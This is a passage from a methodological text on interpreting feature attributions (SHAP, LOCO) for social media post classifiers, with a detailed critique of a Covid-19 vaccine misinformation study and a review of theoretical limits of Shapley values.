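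| Assumption | Asymmetric: sentiment | Asymmetric: pronouns | Causal: sentiment | Causal: pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment influences pronouns | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Pronouns influence sentiment | 0.175 | 0.285 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Something else influences both | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The value for pronouns ranges from 0.07 to 0.285, although the post and the classifier are the same. Choosing between these values requires knowing how the features came to be correlated, which is seldom clear for language. Anger might make people write about themselves, or writing about themselves might lead them to describe bad experiences.

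The third assumption is often the most plausible for features of posts, because the writer's purpose and the length of the post affect most of them. But if all the correlations come from such shared causes, the causal method gives the same values as marginal SHAP and again evaluates the classifier on impossible posts.

Features calculated from other features are an exception. A post's pronoun count and word count determine its pronoun rate, so the asymmetric method would put the two counts first. The rate would then add no information and get zero credit, even if the classifier uses the rate and neither count. That would mislead a validator who wants to know which features the classifier uses.

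### Retraining without a feature

An analyst can also use a method outside the Shapley framework, such as LOCO (Leave Out COvariates), which measures how much a model's prediction error rises without a given feature. This usually means training a second model without that feature, so 13 features require 13 extra models. Utsa's retraining without sentiment features similarly tested a whole group of features at once.

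LOCO values are easy to interpret, but a feature's value shrinks as its correlation with other features rises. Suppose an outcome rises by 1 for each standard deviation of pronoun count, and word count has a correlation of 0.8 with pronoun count. Word count can recover 64% of what pronoun count contributes, so the LOCO value for pronoun count is 0.36 instead of 1, and it would be zero if word count were an exact copy of pronoun count.

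*Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) recommends dividing LOCO by the share of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. Here that gives 0.36 / 0.36 = 1, the square of the correct weight. The correction is exact only for linear models, and it fails when one feature is an exact copy of another, because it then divides zero by zero. In the paper's simulations, ordinary random forests also underestimated the corrected value when features were correlated. Fitting a linear regression first and training the forest on its residuals reduced this error.

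"Feature Importance: A Closer Look at Shapley Values and LOCO" argues that Shapley values don't solve the problem of correlation, although other researchers had suggested they do. The paper uses a version that divides a model's accuracy over a whole dataset among the features, which makes each Shapley value a weighted average of LOCO values from models with different sets of features. Suppose ten features are identical and the outcome depends on only one, with a weight of 1. Each gets a Shapley value of 0.1, so the one that matters looks unimportant. If the outcome instead depends on nine of them, each with a weight of 1, all ten get 8.1, including the one with no effect.

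They also question the properties that people cite to justify Shapley values. Most of the smaller models in the average predict badly, so it isn't obvious why a feature's importance should depend on them. They see no reason for importance scores to add up when features interact, and they doubt that a score ten times higher means a feature is ten times as important.

These are good reasons not to use such values to decide which features matter for an outcome. They apply less directly to explanations of single predictions, especially marginal SHAP explanations, which don't credit features the classifier ignores. LOCO can't replace SHAP for a moderator, because it describes a whole dataset rather than the post under review.

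The decorrelated version of LOCO estimates what a feature's LOCO value would be if the feature were independent of the others. In a linear model, this gives the squared weight regardless of the correlation. But it relies on predictions for combinations of feature values that may never occur. In one simulation, Verdinelli and Wasserman made a second feature depend closely on the square of the first, which left large regions without data. The decorrelated value for the first feature was far too low. They describe correcting for correlation as a "Faustian bargain" because it replaces one bias with another, and they prefer the divided version of LOCO.

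In their earlier paper, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggested the simpler option of removing the features most correlated with the one of interest before calculating its LOCO value. Their examples used a correlation of 0.5 as the cut-off. For pronoun count, this might mean dropping word count. The score would then measure what pronouns add when the model has no measure of post length, which is a different question. Another option is to measure the feature as part of a group, adding the next most correlated feature each time. If pronoun count scores low alone but much higher together with word count, the low score came from overlap, not irrelevance.

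### Using a model whose effects can be read directly

An additive model draws a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. It has no interactions to divide among features, so a feature's marginal SHAP value is the height of its curve for this post minus the curve's average height. Posts with impossible combinations of features don't distort this value, because changing one feature has the same effect whatever the others are.

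Correlation still affects the curves themselves. If two sentiment tools nearly always agree, the training data contain little evidence about which should get the weight, and retraining on slightly different posts could shift the weight from one to the other. Readers can see exactly how the model uses each tool, but they can't conclude from the curves that one matters more for the outcome.

Logistic regression is the simplest additive model, with a straight line for each feature on the log-odds scale. Goyal and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of more complex models on their Reddit comments, using AUC:

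| Model | One model for all communities | Separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| ModernBERT, a transformer | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Switching from XGBoost to logistic regression lowered performance by 0.01 in one case and raised it by 0.02 in the other, so the boosted trees' ability to combine features helped little. The transformer was better by 0.05 to 0.08. This comparison probably understates how much performance a readable model would lose, because the logistic regression also used sentence embeddings, whose weights nobody can interpret. The test of different feature sets started with the embeddings and added the hand-designed features, so it doesn't show how well the hand-designed features would do alone.

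Analysts can also give the same classifier fewer features. Removing duplicate features leaves less credit to split and fewer ways to create impossible posts. Utsa's anxiety classifier lost little accuracy without its six sentiment features, so he could have explained a model with seven features instead of 13. But no explanation of the smaller model would show whether the remaining features were proxies for sentiment.

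## Reading SHAP summary plots: a study of vaccine tweets

Researchers who use a classifier to study how people write often publish a summary plot, which combines the SHAP values of many posts in one chart and ranks the features. The plot shows how numbers computed from the posts affected one model's output, though it can be mistaken for a description of the posts themselves.

### How the chart is built

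To make a summary plot, the analyst computes SHAP values for a set of posts. Each feature gets a horizontal line, and each post appears as a dot on every line, placed at that feature's SHAP value for the post. Dots pile up where many posts have similar values. A dot's colour shows the feature's value in that post, usually red for high and blue for low. The features appear in order of mean absolute SHAP value, with the largest at the top.

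A reader also needs to know which class the output refers to. Kapoor and colleagues state this in the captions of their plots of Twitter accounts. In the plot comparing suspended and normal accounts, dots to the right of zero mark feature values that push the prediction towards "normal". A reader who assumed they pushed it towards "suspended" would misread the direction of every effect.

The tree from the earlier example, which estimated whether a post described its author's own experience, shows where the ranking comes from. Its marginal SHAP values for all 100 posts are:

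| Posts | Sentiment | Pronouns | SHAP value of sentiment | SHAP value of pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Not negative | Fewer than three | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| 10 | Not negative | Three or more | −0.26 | 0.02 |
| 30 | Negative | Three or more | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 10 | Negative | Fewer than three | 0.20 | −0.14 |
| Mean absolute value | | | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Sentiment therefore goes at the top of the chart. The ranking uses absolute values because positive and negative values cancel out. In this example, the signed values average zero for both features.

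### What the average hides

No post in the table has a SHAP value of 0.09 for pronouns. The pronoun count moves the output by 0.14 in negative posts and by 0.06 or less in the others. The dots in the summary plot show some of this variation. Posts with three or more pronouns all have the same colour, but some sit at 0.02 and others at 0.14, so the effect of pronouns depends on something else. A bar chart of the averages, another common way to present SHAP values, shows neither this spread nor the direction of the effect.

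Averaging also lowers the rank of features that matter a lot in a few posts. Suppose a linear model adds 0.40 to a tweet's score if it contains a certain hashtag, and 5% of tweets do. The hashtag's SHAP value is 0.38 for those tweets and −0.02 for the rest, so its mean absolute value is 0.038. Another feature, present in half of all tweets, adds only 0.10. Its SHAP value is 0.05 or −0.05 for every tweet, so its mean absolute value is 0.05 and it ranks higher. But in a tweet that contains the hashtag, the hashtag moves the score more than seven times as far as the other feature does.

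The ranking also depends on which posts the analyst explains. If half of the explained tweets had the hashtag, its mean absolute value would be 0.20 and it would easily rank first. A different sample of posts can therefore change the ranking even when the model stays the same.

### Fourteen kinds of feature

For *Misleading the Covid-19 vaccination discourse on Twitter*, Sharma, Sharma and Datta (2021) collected 114,635 English tweets about Covid-19 vaccines posted between September 2020 and March 2021. They wanted to know how misleading tweets differ from others and whether a classifier could tell them apart using features people understand.

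The study used 14 kinds of feature: sentiment, emotions, hashtags, average length, type-token ratio, and measures of nouns, pronouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, conjunctions, determiners, stop words (common words such as "the" and "is") and question words. A random forest reached 0.90 accuracy. In its summary plot, sentiment ranked first and hashtags last.

The researchers used the plot's colours to infer which way each feature pushed the forest's predictions. On their reading, lower sentiment scores and fewer nouns and conjunctions pushed it towards "misleading", as did high values of most other features, including pronouns. Butt and colleagues, whose study of rumours shares two authors with this one, read their plot in the same way.

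The direction of influence has no clear meaning for the emotions feature. The emotion tool scored each tweet for anger, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and the researchers one-hot encoded the result, which normally produces a separate yes-or-no column for each emotion. Five such columns have no common scale from low to high, but the researchers treat emotions as a single feature with a negative influence. It is unclear what a red dot on that line would mean.

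Sentiment could also rank first even if common words mattered more as a group, because SHAP splits the credit for common words over several lines of the chart. Many pronouns, determiners and conjunctions count as stop words too, so one "the" can raise both the determiner and stop-word features.

### Labels that came from another model

The forest learned from human judgements only indirectly. According to the preprint, the researchers labelled 1,246 tweets by hand and used 857 of them to train XLNet, a transformer, which agreed with the human labels on 97% of the other 389. XLNet then labelled the rest of the corpus, and the forest learned to predict those labels from the hand-designed features. SHAP therefore explains how the forest predicts XLNet's labels rather than human ones.

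The labels seem fairly accurate. When the researchers checked another 1,000 tweets by hand, they found that XLNet labeled 98% of them correctly. If that holds for the whole corpus, about 2,300 tweets have wrong labels, and the forest's accuracy measured against human labels would be between 0.88 and 0.92. Wrong labels would distort the explanation mainly if they followed a pattern. For example, if XLNet tended to label angry but accurate tweets as misleading, the forest would learn to associate anger with misinformation. SHAP values would correctly show that association but not that it came from wrong labels.

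The larger problem is that the forest can agree with XLNet for different reasons. XLNet processes the words of a tweet, and tweets in the two classes use very different words. Only seven words are among the 50 most frequent in both classes. The forest receives only counts and scores, so its SHAP values show which of those happen to predict XLNet's decision and can't show which words led to it.

In the preprint, Sharma and colleagues argue that the consistency between the two models makes both more credible. This argument is circular because they trained the forest to agree with XLNet. High agreement shows that the features carry information about XLNet's labels, but only the manual checks provide evidence that those labels are right.

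The human labels also have a limitation that accuracy figures don't reveal. The researchers counted a tweet as misleading if it departed from the evidence reported by news media or bodies such as the World Health Organization, but also if it used facts in a way that encouraged vaccine hesitancy. One of their examples is a joke that people will start to insult each other according to which vaccine they had, which makes no checkable factual claim. The "misleading" class therefore contains some tweets that are only unfriendly to vaccines, and these are likely to use negative words. Part of the link between negative sentiment and misinformation may come from this definition.

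### What the sentiment score measured

The researchers measured sentiment with VADER. One tweet described a dream in which an angel promised that people would develop antibodies within days without vaccination. The study counts this tweet as misleading, but VADER scored it as positive.

VADER measures the tone of the words and can't recognise an author's attitude to vaccines. To check it, the researchers judged the sentiment of 150 tweets themselves, 50 from each of VADER's categories, and agreed with it on 96%. This is good evidence that VADER captured tone, but it doesn't show how often a positive tone goes with scepticism about vaccines, or a negative one with support. In another of their examples, a non-misleading tweet quotes a Pfizer scientist and then calls Donald Trump a liar, and the accusation gave the tweet a negative score.

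SHAP does not check whether the scores are correct. If the forest associates high sentiment scores with accurate tweets, the angel tweet's score will push its prediction in the wrong direction. The SHAP value will describe that push correctly, but the chart will not show that the score fails to reflect the tweet's meaning.

The paper suggests that misleading tweets with positive scores sugar-coat their message to trick readers. But a word list that can't detect scepticism would give such tweets positive scores even if their writers didn't mean to trick anyone.

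Cleaning the text may have added further errors. The preprint's cleaning steps include removing stop words and punctuation, lowercasing and stemming, with stop words kept only for the analysis of syntax. The paper doesn't make clear whether VADER ran on the cleaned text, but if it did, most of VADER's grammar rules could not have applied. Standard stop-word lists include "not", so "the vaccine is not safe" would become "vaccin safe" and get a positive score. Stemming also turns "horrible" into "horribl", which isn't in VADER's word list.

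The hashtag feature has a similar weakness. The researchers list hashtags found mostly in one class, such as #untestedvaccine in misleading tweets and #vaccinatedandproud in the others, and note that these can indicate a tweet's class. But if the feature is a count, as its name and the rest of the list suggest, each of these hashtags adds one to it. The forest would then have no information about which hashtags a tweet contains, so the feature's last place in the ranking would be weak evidence that hashtags are uninformative.

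### The accuracy of the forest

The value of the summary plot depends on the model it explains, and the forest's accuracy of 0.90 is hard to interpret. The paper describes both the training set of 91,708 tweets and the test set of 22,927 as balanced. But together they make up the whole corpus, which is split 70:30 between the two classes, so they can't both contain equal numbers of each class.

Resampling could have balanced the classes, but it would have changed the total to about 69,000 tweets by discarding some from the larger class, or about 160,000 by copying some from the smaller one. The paper doesn't describe either step. "Balanced" might mean only that both sets have the same 70:30 mix. In that case, always guessing the larger class would give an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for equal classes.

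The results for the other models are also unusual:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.90 |
| Extra trees, a similar ensemble | 0.90 |
| Single decision tree | 0.88 |
| XGBoost | 0.75 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.74 |
| LightGBM | 0.73 |
| AdaBoost | 0.70 |

Boosted trees usually do about as well as random forests on tables of features, and better than a single tree. Here a single tree beat XGBoost by 13 points. One possible explanation is that the same tweets appeared in both the training and test sets, either as retweets or because the researchers duplicated tweets before splitting the corpus. A tree grown to full depth can memorise individual training tweets and then classify their copies correctly. XGBoost limits the depth of its trees by default, so it memorises less.

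This is a guess. The k-nearest neighbours method classifies a tweet by the most similar training tweets, so it should also gain something from duplicates, yet it reached only 0.74. If the guess is right, the forest used its features partly to recognise tweets it had already seen, and the SHAP values include credit for that. Removing the duplicates and retraining the models would settle the question.

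Resampling can affect an explanation even when researchers describe the resampling well. Kapoor and colleagues had 100,000 normal accounts but only 1,626 restored ones, so they used SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by interpolating between similar real ones. If they used it to equalise the two classes, as is common, about 98% of the restored accounts in the training data were artificial. The summary plot would then partly show how the model responds to artificial accounts.

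### Removing features from the bottom up

To check the ranking, Sharma and colleagues retrained the forest without some of the lower-ranked features:

| Features removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Hashtags | 0.89 |
| Adjectives and everything ranked below them | 0.88 |
| Type-token ratio and everything ranked below it | 0.87 |
| Emotions and everything ranked below them | 0.86 |

The paper concludes that every feature is both valuable and necessary. "Necessary" is too strong for hashtags, since removing them lowers accuracy by about one point. Because of rounding, the true loss could be anywhere between almost nothing and two points. A random forest's accuracy also varies a little with its random seed, and the paper reports results for a single seed.

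The experiment doesn't test the order of the features either, because it removes them only from the bottom of the ranking. To show that sentiment belongs first, the researchers would have to remove sentiment alone and find that accuracy fell further than it did without hashtags. Even then, SHAP values and drops in accuracy could differ for good reasons. Stop words, for example, might add very little to a model that already has pronouns, determiners and conjunctions, even if their SHAP values are high.

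The paper also proposes that highly correlated features should be close together in the SHAP ranking. It cites two pairs as confirmation: stop words and verbs, which are strongly correlated and rank near each other, and sentiment and determiners, which are weakly correlated and rank far apart.

Two nearly identical features can rank next to each other because the trees in a random forest often divide their tests between them. But if the model uses only one of them, marginal SHAP gives the other no credit. Unrelated features can also rank next to each other, since every ranking of 14 features has 13 neighbouring pairs, whatever their correlations.

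Two pairs are far too few to settle the question. Fourteen features form 91 pairs, and in a random ordering, 27% of those pairs would be within two places of each other. A better test would compare correlation with distance in rank across all 91 pairs, then shuffle the ranking many times to see how often chance produces an equally close match.

### Pronouns that point both ways

When the researchers compared the two classes directly, they found more pronouns in non-misleading tweets, but they later read the SHAP plot as showing more in misleading tweets. They don't comment on the conflict.

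One of the statements could be a slip, but they could also both describe the data and the model correctly. Suppose a model computes a score for how misleading a tweet is from two features, pronouns (P) and stop words (W), each measured in standard deviations from its average:

score = 0.5P − W

If stop words are held fixed, each extra standard deviation of pronouns raises the score by 0.5. But pronouns and stop words have a correlation of 0.8, so tweets with one more standard deviation of pronouns also have, on average, 0.8 standard deviations more stop words, which lowers the score by 0.8. The covariance of the score with P is therefore 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Tweets with many pronouns have lower scores on average, and a direct comparison of the classes would show more pronouns in the non-misleading class.

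Marginal SHAP gives pronouns a value of 0.5P, which rises with P, so every red dot on the summary plot would be on the right and every blue dot on the left. A reader who took the plot as a description of the tweets would conclude that misleading tweets have more pronouns, which is false here.

Conditional SHAP instead gives pronouns a value of −0.1 in a tweet with P = W = 1, whose score is −0.5. Given only the pronouns, the expected score is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so pronouns contribute −0.3 if they are added first. Given only the stop words, the expected score is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so adding the pronouns raises it by 0.1 to −0.5. The SHAP value is the average of these two contributions.

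| | Pronouns | Stop words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Conditional SHAP | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

For the same tweet and model, the sign of the SHAP value for pronouns depends on the method. Over many tweets, the conditional values for pronouns would tend to fall as P rises, which agrees with the direct comparison, but red and blue dots would overlap on both sides of zero.

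Stop words can't have the same role in the vaccine study as in this example, because the researchers read them as pushing towards "misleading". Conjunctions could have that role, because they pushed away from "misleading" and longer tweets tend to have more conjunctions as well as more pronouns.

The type-token ratio has the same conflict. Misleading tweets were less lexically diverse in the direct comparison, but the researchers read the plot as showing that a higher ratio pushes the forest towards "misleading". Stop words could explain this. Longer tweets have more stop words and lower ratios, so tweets with low ratios might get high "misleading" scores because of their stop words, even though a low ratio by itself lowers the score.

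The raw difference in pronouns was also small enough for other features to outweigh it easily. The paper reports a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁸⁰ from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With more than 100,000 tweets, even a small gap can produce a tiny p-value. If the test covered the whole corpus, the gap was about six percentage points. This means that for any number of pronouns, the shares of misleading and non-misleading tweets with at most that many differ by no more than about six points.

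The conflict over pronouns could still be a slip. The paper describes only a few features individually and says that "the remaining features" have a positive influence, a phrase that may wrongly include some that don't. The paper has other small errors. It gives XGBoost's precision and recall as 0.75 and its F1 score as 0.77, although F1 can't be higher than both, and it reports a learning rate for the random forest, which doesn't have one. The paper doesn't include enough information to tell whether correlation or a slip caused the conflict. The researchers released their code and the tweets' identifiers, so someone who could still retrieve the tweets could find out by plotting each tweet's pronoun count against both its label and its SHAP value.

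Kapoor and colleagues' comparison of restored and normal accounts shows a similar conflict. Longer tweets pushed the prediction towards "restored" when length was measured in characters and towards "normal" when it was measured in words. The two measures must be closely correlated, so neither line of the chart alone shows that one group writes longer tweets. Together, the two effects may reflect the length of words or links, which changes the character count but not the word count.

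Butt and colleagues found that rumours scored slightly lower on average than other tweets (7.22 compared with 7.76) on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, which estimates the school grade needed to read a text. In their summary plot, however, higher scores pushed predictions towards "rumour". This example is weaker because the averages cover eight news events, while the plot covers only the attack on *Charlie Hebdo*.

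### From the model to the writer

The researchers go furthest beyond the evidence when they explain the noun count. They suggest that misleading tweets contain fewer nouns and conjunctions because these tweets are meant to entice readers with fancy words or catchy phrases, whereas other tweets deliver accurate information.

The SHAP plot supports only the claim that the forest's output falls as the noun count rises. Counting the nouns in each class would show whether misleading tweets contain fewer of them. Neither the plot nor the counts would show what the tweets' writers were trying to do, since a low noun count could also come from jokes, personal replies or arguments.

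The study directly compared the sentiment scores of misleading tweets with those of other tweets. Negative scores were the most common among misleading tweets, and positive scores were the most common among the others. This comparison doesn't depend on SHAP, and it gives good support within this corpus to the claim that misleading tweets sound more negative, apart from the problems with the labels and with VADER.

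### How newer studies handle the same problems

Ibrahim, Dalloua and colleagues (2026) make many of these distinctions in *AraEngage*. They used a random forest and SHAP to study which features of 10,000 Arabic news posts on Facebook were associated with more likes, comments and shares. They state that SHAP values describe how the fitted model uses a feature, and that a positive value for short posts doesn't mean shortening a post would bring more engagement.

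Ibrahim and colleagues also found a conflict over post length, like the one over pronouns. Average engagement was highest for posts of 300 to 500 characters and those over 1,000, but the SHAP values indicated that being short raised a post's predicted engagement. The averages used raw counts of reactions, whereas the model predicted engagement relative to a page's number of followers and also took other features into account, such as the type of page. The researchers explain that either difference could have reversed the direction, and that they can't tell from their evidence which one did. They say the missing analysis is a comparison of engagement per follower across post lengths, before any adjustment for other features.

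The study's discussion of measurement error is the most useful part for anyone working with word lists. Arabic writing usually omits short vowels, so different words can look identical. The list of commands included a word meaning "express!" that is spelled the same as a common preposition meaning "via", and this form occurred 845 times. The list of hedges included a particle that means "may" before one form of a verb and "has indeed" before another, so it counted doubt and certainty together. Both features had SHAP values near zero. The researchers warn that these values are not evidence that commands or hedges are unrelated to engagement, because the features didn't measure either properly.

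They also caution that posts from the same Facebook page could appear in both the training and test data, so the forest may have learned patterns specific to particular pages. The forest explained 38% of the variation in engagement, but they say this figure applies to new posts from known pages, not to new pages. They add that the feature ranking comes from a single fitted model, and that they didn't measure how much it would change if the data were split differently. Goyal and colleagues did measure this for their Reddit models.

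Warnings don't make the measurements more reliable, though. Ibrahim and colleagues propose better word lists but haven't tested them against human judgements. They report that positive posts got more predicted engagement, contrary to findings for English news, but they didn't check their sentiment classifier on this corpus, and it processed only the first 512 characters of long posts.

Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, replicated a system that detects AI-written text in English and Spanish and added 26 stylistic features. To assess the features, they retrained a random forest without each group, shuffled groups to see how much performance fell, and examined signed SHAP values. Lexical diversity came out as the most useful of the added groups in all three tests.

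They also repeated their experiments with three random seeds, which changed the conclusion. The new features raised the average F1 score of a forest based only on linguistic features by 0.015 to 0.025, but these gains were no larger than the variation between seeds. When they also gave the forest probabilities from a neural network that measured how predictable each text was, the gains shrank to between 0.002 and 0.010. Shuffling those probabilities lowered F1 by 0.299, while shuffling lexical diversity lowered it by 0.035. With a single seed, as in the vaccine study, the small gains could have been mistaken for proof that the new features were needed.

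The signed SHAP values showed that the direction of lexical diversity's effect depended on the classification task. A higher value of one diversity measure pushed predictions towards "AI" when the task was to separate AI-written from human text, but the same measure separated the models differently when the task was to identify which model had written a text. A chart of absolute values would have ranked lexical diversity highly for both tasks without showing this difference. Skurla and colleagues therefore avoid calling lexical diversity a general marker of AI-written text.

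Agreement between the three checks is limited evidence about how AI systems write, because all three examine models trained on the same data. The training texts were legal documents, tweets and encyclopedia articles, while the test texts were news and reviews. On the English test of distinguishing AI from human text, the forest with only linguistic features had an F1 score of 0.43, below the roughly 0.5 expected from random guessing. SHAP can explain how that forest uses lexical diversity, but what the forest learned evidently didn't carry over to news and reviews.

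## What an attribution does and does not reveal about the model

If SHAP values are exact and the analyst has stated the value function and the background data, a validator can safely conclude that the values add up to the prediction minus the base value. A nonzero marginal SHAP value also proves that the model uses the feature for at least some inputs, since a feature that never affects the output always gets zero. But a SHAP value often doesn't show how the prediction would change if the feature changed, which is what most readers want to know.

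### One attribution, opposite responses

Suppose four classifiers use only the number of first-person pronouns, and the background data contain equal numbers of posts with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 of them. With a single feature, the SHAP value is the output minus the average output. For a post with three pronouns:

| Classifier | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average | SHAP value at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
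| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.72 | −0.12 |

The pronoun count has the same SHAP value in classifiers A and B, but adding a fourth pronoun raises A's output and lowers B's. Adding or removing one pronoun changes the outputs of A, C and D identically, yet the SHAP values are positive, zero and negative, respectively. These differences come entirely from the classifiers' outputs on posts with no pronouns or one, which are unlike the post under review. More features don't remove the problem, because if a classifier adds their effects to the outputs in any of these rows, the pronoun count keeps the same marginal SHAP value.

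### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

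The theorem concerns someone who sees only the attribution for one input and has to decide between two ways the model might behave near that input, such as its output rising or falling as the pronoun count grows. For any decision rule, the guaranteed success rates on models that rise and models that fall add up to at most 100%, which a coin flip already achieves with 50% on each.

The proof assumes that some of the background data lies outside the range of values in question, as the posts with zero or one pronoun do in the table. It also assumes that the model comes from a class flexible enough to behave in any chosen way inside that range while following straight-line pieces outside it. One can then fix the model's behaviour near the input and change it elsewhere until the average produces any chosen attribution. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. The proof doesn't strictly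 cover trees, because their outputs change in steps, but boosted trees could produce every row of the table above.

The guarantee covers only the worst case, so it does not establish how often SHAP misleads people about the models they train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues give one average-case result, for a family of one-feature polynomials with a randomly drawn coefficient. At the input they consider, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the model's response between 25% and 50% of the time.

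Another set of experiments used neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Each feature's value was moved up and down by as much as 10% of its range to see whether higher values raised the model's output. In almost all the experiments, predicting this from the feature's SHAP attribution was close to guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

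Part of this failure comes from how Bilodeau and colleagues read the SHAP values. They predicted that raising a feature would raise the output whenever its SHAP value exceeded some threshold. But in the earlier logistic regression, where each hashtag adds 0.5 to the score, a tweet with two hashtags gets a SHAP value of 0.4 for them and a tweet with none gets −0.6, even though another hashtag would raise both scores. The rule would do badly even on a linear model, where anyone can recover the weight by dividing the SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average. The experiments are good evidence against reading a SHAP value's sign as the direction in which the output would move, which Bilodeau and colleagues say matches published uses of SHAP, but weaker evidence about what a careful reader could learn from the values.

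A SHAP value near zero doesn't establish that a feature has no effect, as Classifier C shows, but people also commonly read it that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival measure.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also shows that attributions to individual features fail for some very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, while attributions to groups can succeed. The features of social media posts often overlap, which is another reason to group them when explaining a classifier.

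### Questions that escape the theorems

The theorems restrict only what one can learn from a single attribution. Someone who wants to know how classifier A responds to a fourth pronoun can still change the pronoun count and run the classifier again.

Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many model runs it takes to detect whether changing a feature changes the output, when there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output can't change by more than the feature does, and we want to detect whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. With one feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detection after five random trials. With ten features that may have to change together, it takes roughly 20,000 trials to pass 90%. Tree models have no such limit because their outputs jump. But if a feature is a count, it has few possible values, so a program can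 try them all.

SHAP values from several posts can also show how a classifier's output changes with a feature, which a single value can't. For example, the SHAP values for pronoun count in posts with two, three and four pronouns might be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in classifier A, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in classifier B. The value at three pronouns is the same in both, but a plot of SHAP values against pronoun counts would rise for A and fall for B. For any model without interactions, marginal SHAP values show how the output changes with each feature. Interactions make the plot harder to read because each point then also depends on the post's other features.

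### Credit for features that cannot change the prediction

The tree trained on 100 posts outputs 0.2 for every post without negative sentiment, without using the pronoun count. The pronoun count still gets a marginal SHAP value of −0.06 in most of these posts, because it can affect the output for posts with negative sentiment.

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) regard Shapley values as misleading. They look for minimal sets of feature values that guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if removing anything from it would lose the guarantee. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one of these sets, and irrelevant otherwise.

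One of their examples has three yes-or-no features. Adapted to social media posts, it describes a classifier that first checks for first-person pronouns. If it finds any, it outputs 1 when the sentiment is negative and 0 otherwise. If it finds none, it outputs 1 when there is a hashtag and 0 otherwise. All eight combinations of features are equally likely.

A post with pronouns, a hashtag and no negative sentiment gets 0. Its pronouns and its sentiment together guarantee that output, and no other minimal set does, so the hashtag is irrelevant. The average outputs are:

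| Known features | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Pronouns | 0.50 |
| Sentiment | 0.25 |
| Hashtag | 0.75 |
| Pronouns and sentiment | 0 |
| Pronouns and hashtag | 0.50 |
| Sentiment and hashtag | 0.50 |
| All three | 0 |

The hashtag adds 0.25 if it comes first or if only sentiment comes before it, and nothing if the pronouns come before it. Its SHAP value is therefore 1/3 × 0.25 + 1/6 × 0.25 = 0.125, even though changing only the hashtag could not alter the output.

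A relevant feature can also get a SHAP value of zero. If the same post had negative sentiment, the output would be 1. Negative sentiment with either pronouns or a hashtag would guarantee that output, so all three features would be relevant. But pronouns would get a SHAP value of zero, because they raise the average output by 0.25 when added after sentiment alone and lower it by 0.25 when added after the hashtag alone.

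In a single prediction, SHAP can give no credit to the feature that determines the score and some credit to an irrelevant one. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a case with two yes-or-no features and a numerical score. Suppose that a post with pronouns always scores 1, while a post without them scores 1.5 if it has a hashtag and −0.5 if it doesn't. For a post with both, the pronouns alone determine the score. Taking them into account before the hashtag raises the average score from 0.75 to 1, and taking them into account after it lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. SHAP averages these two changes, so the pronouns get a value of zero. The hashtag gets 0.25, even though removing it wouldn't change the post's score.

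*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes-or-no features from four up, there is a classifier and an input for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) contains more proofs of this kind.

Such cases occur in published decision trees as well as in invented functions. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, checked one tree for diagnosing meningitis and one for judging ripeness. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 19.7% of inputs to the meningitis tree and 16.8% of inputs to the ripeness tree. They counted every possible combination of feature values once, however rare, so these percentages don't show how often a doctor using the meningitis tree would meet the problem.

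### Replies to the critique, and a different value function

Huang and Marques-Silva consider the obvious objection that SHAP values measure something other than relevance, but say they can't see what meaning the values could have that would not mislead people. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero, and argue that their own examples refute it under any ordinary meaning of "influence".

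That argument refutes the quoted claim but not SHAP as defined. In the three-feature example, learning that a post has a hashtag raises the classifier's expected output from 0.50 to 0.75. The SHAP value averages changes like this one over coalitions, including those in which the pronouns are still unknown. It can help explain why the output for this post differs from the average, but it doesn't tell a user what to change.

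They also answer the objection that other versions of SHAP might do better, reporting that the problems were more frequent in their first experiments, which used values from a single baseline row. They reply to the objection that the examples are artificial by arguing that one counterexample is enough to refute a theory. This is fair for a universal claim, but a validator also has to know how common the problem is for real posts.

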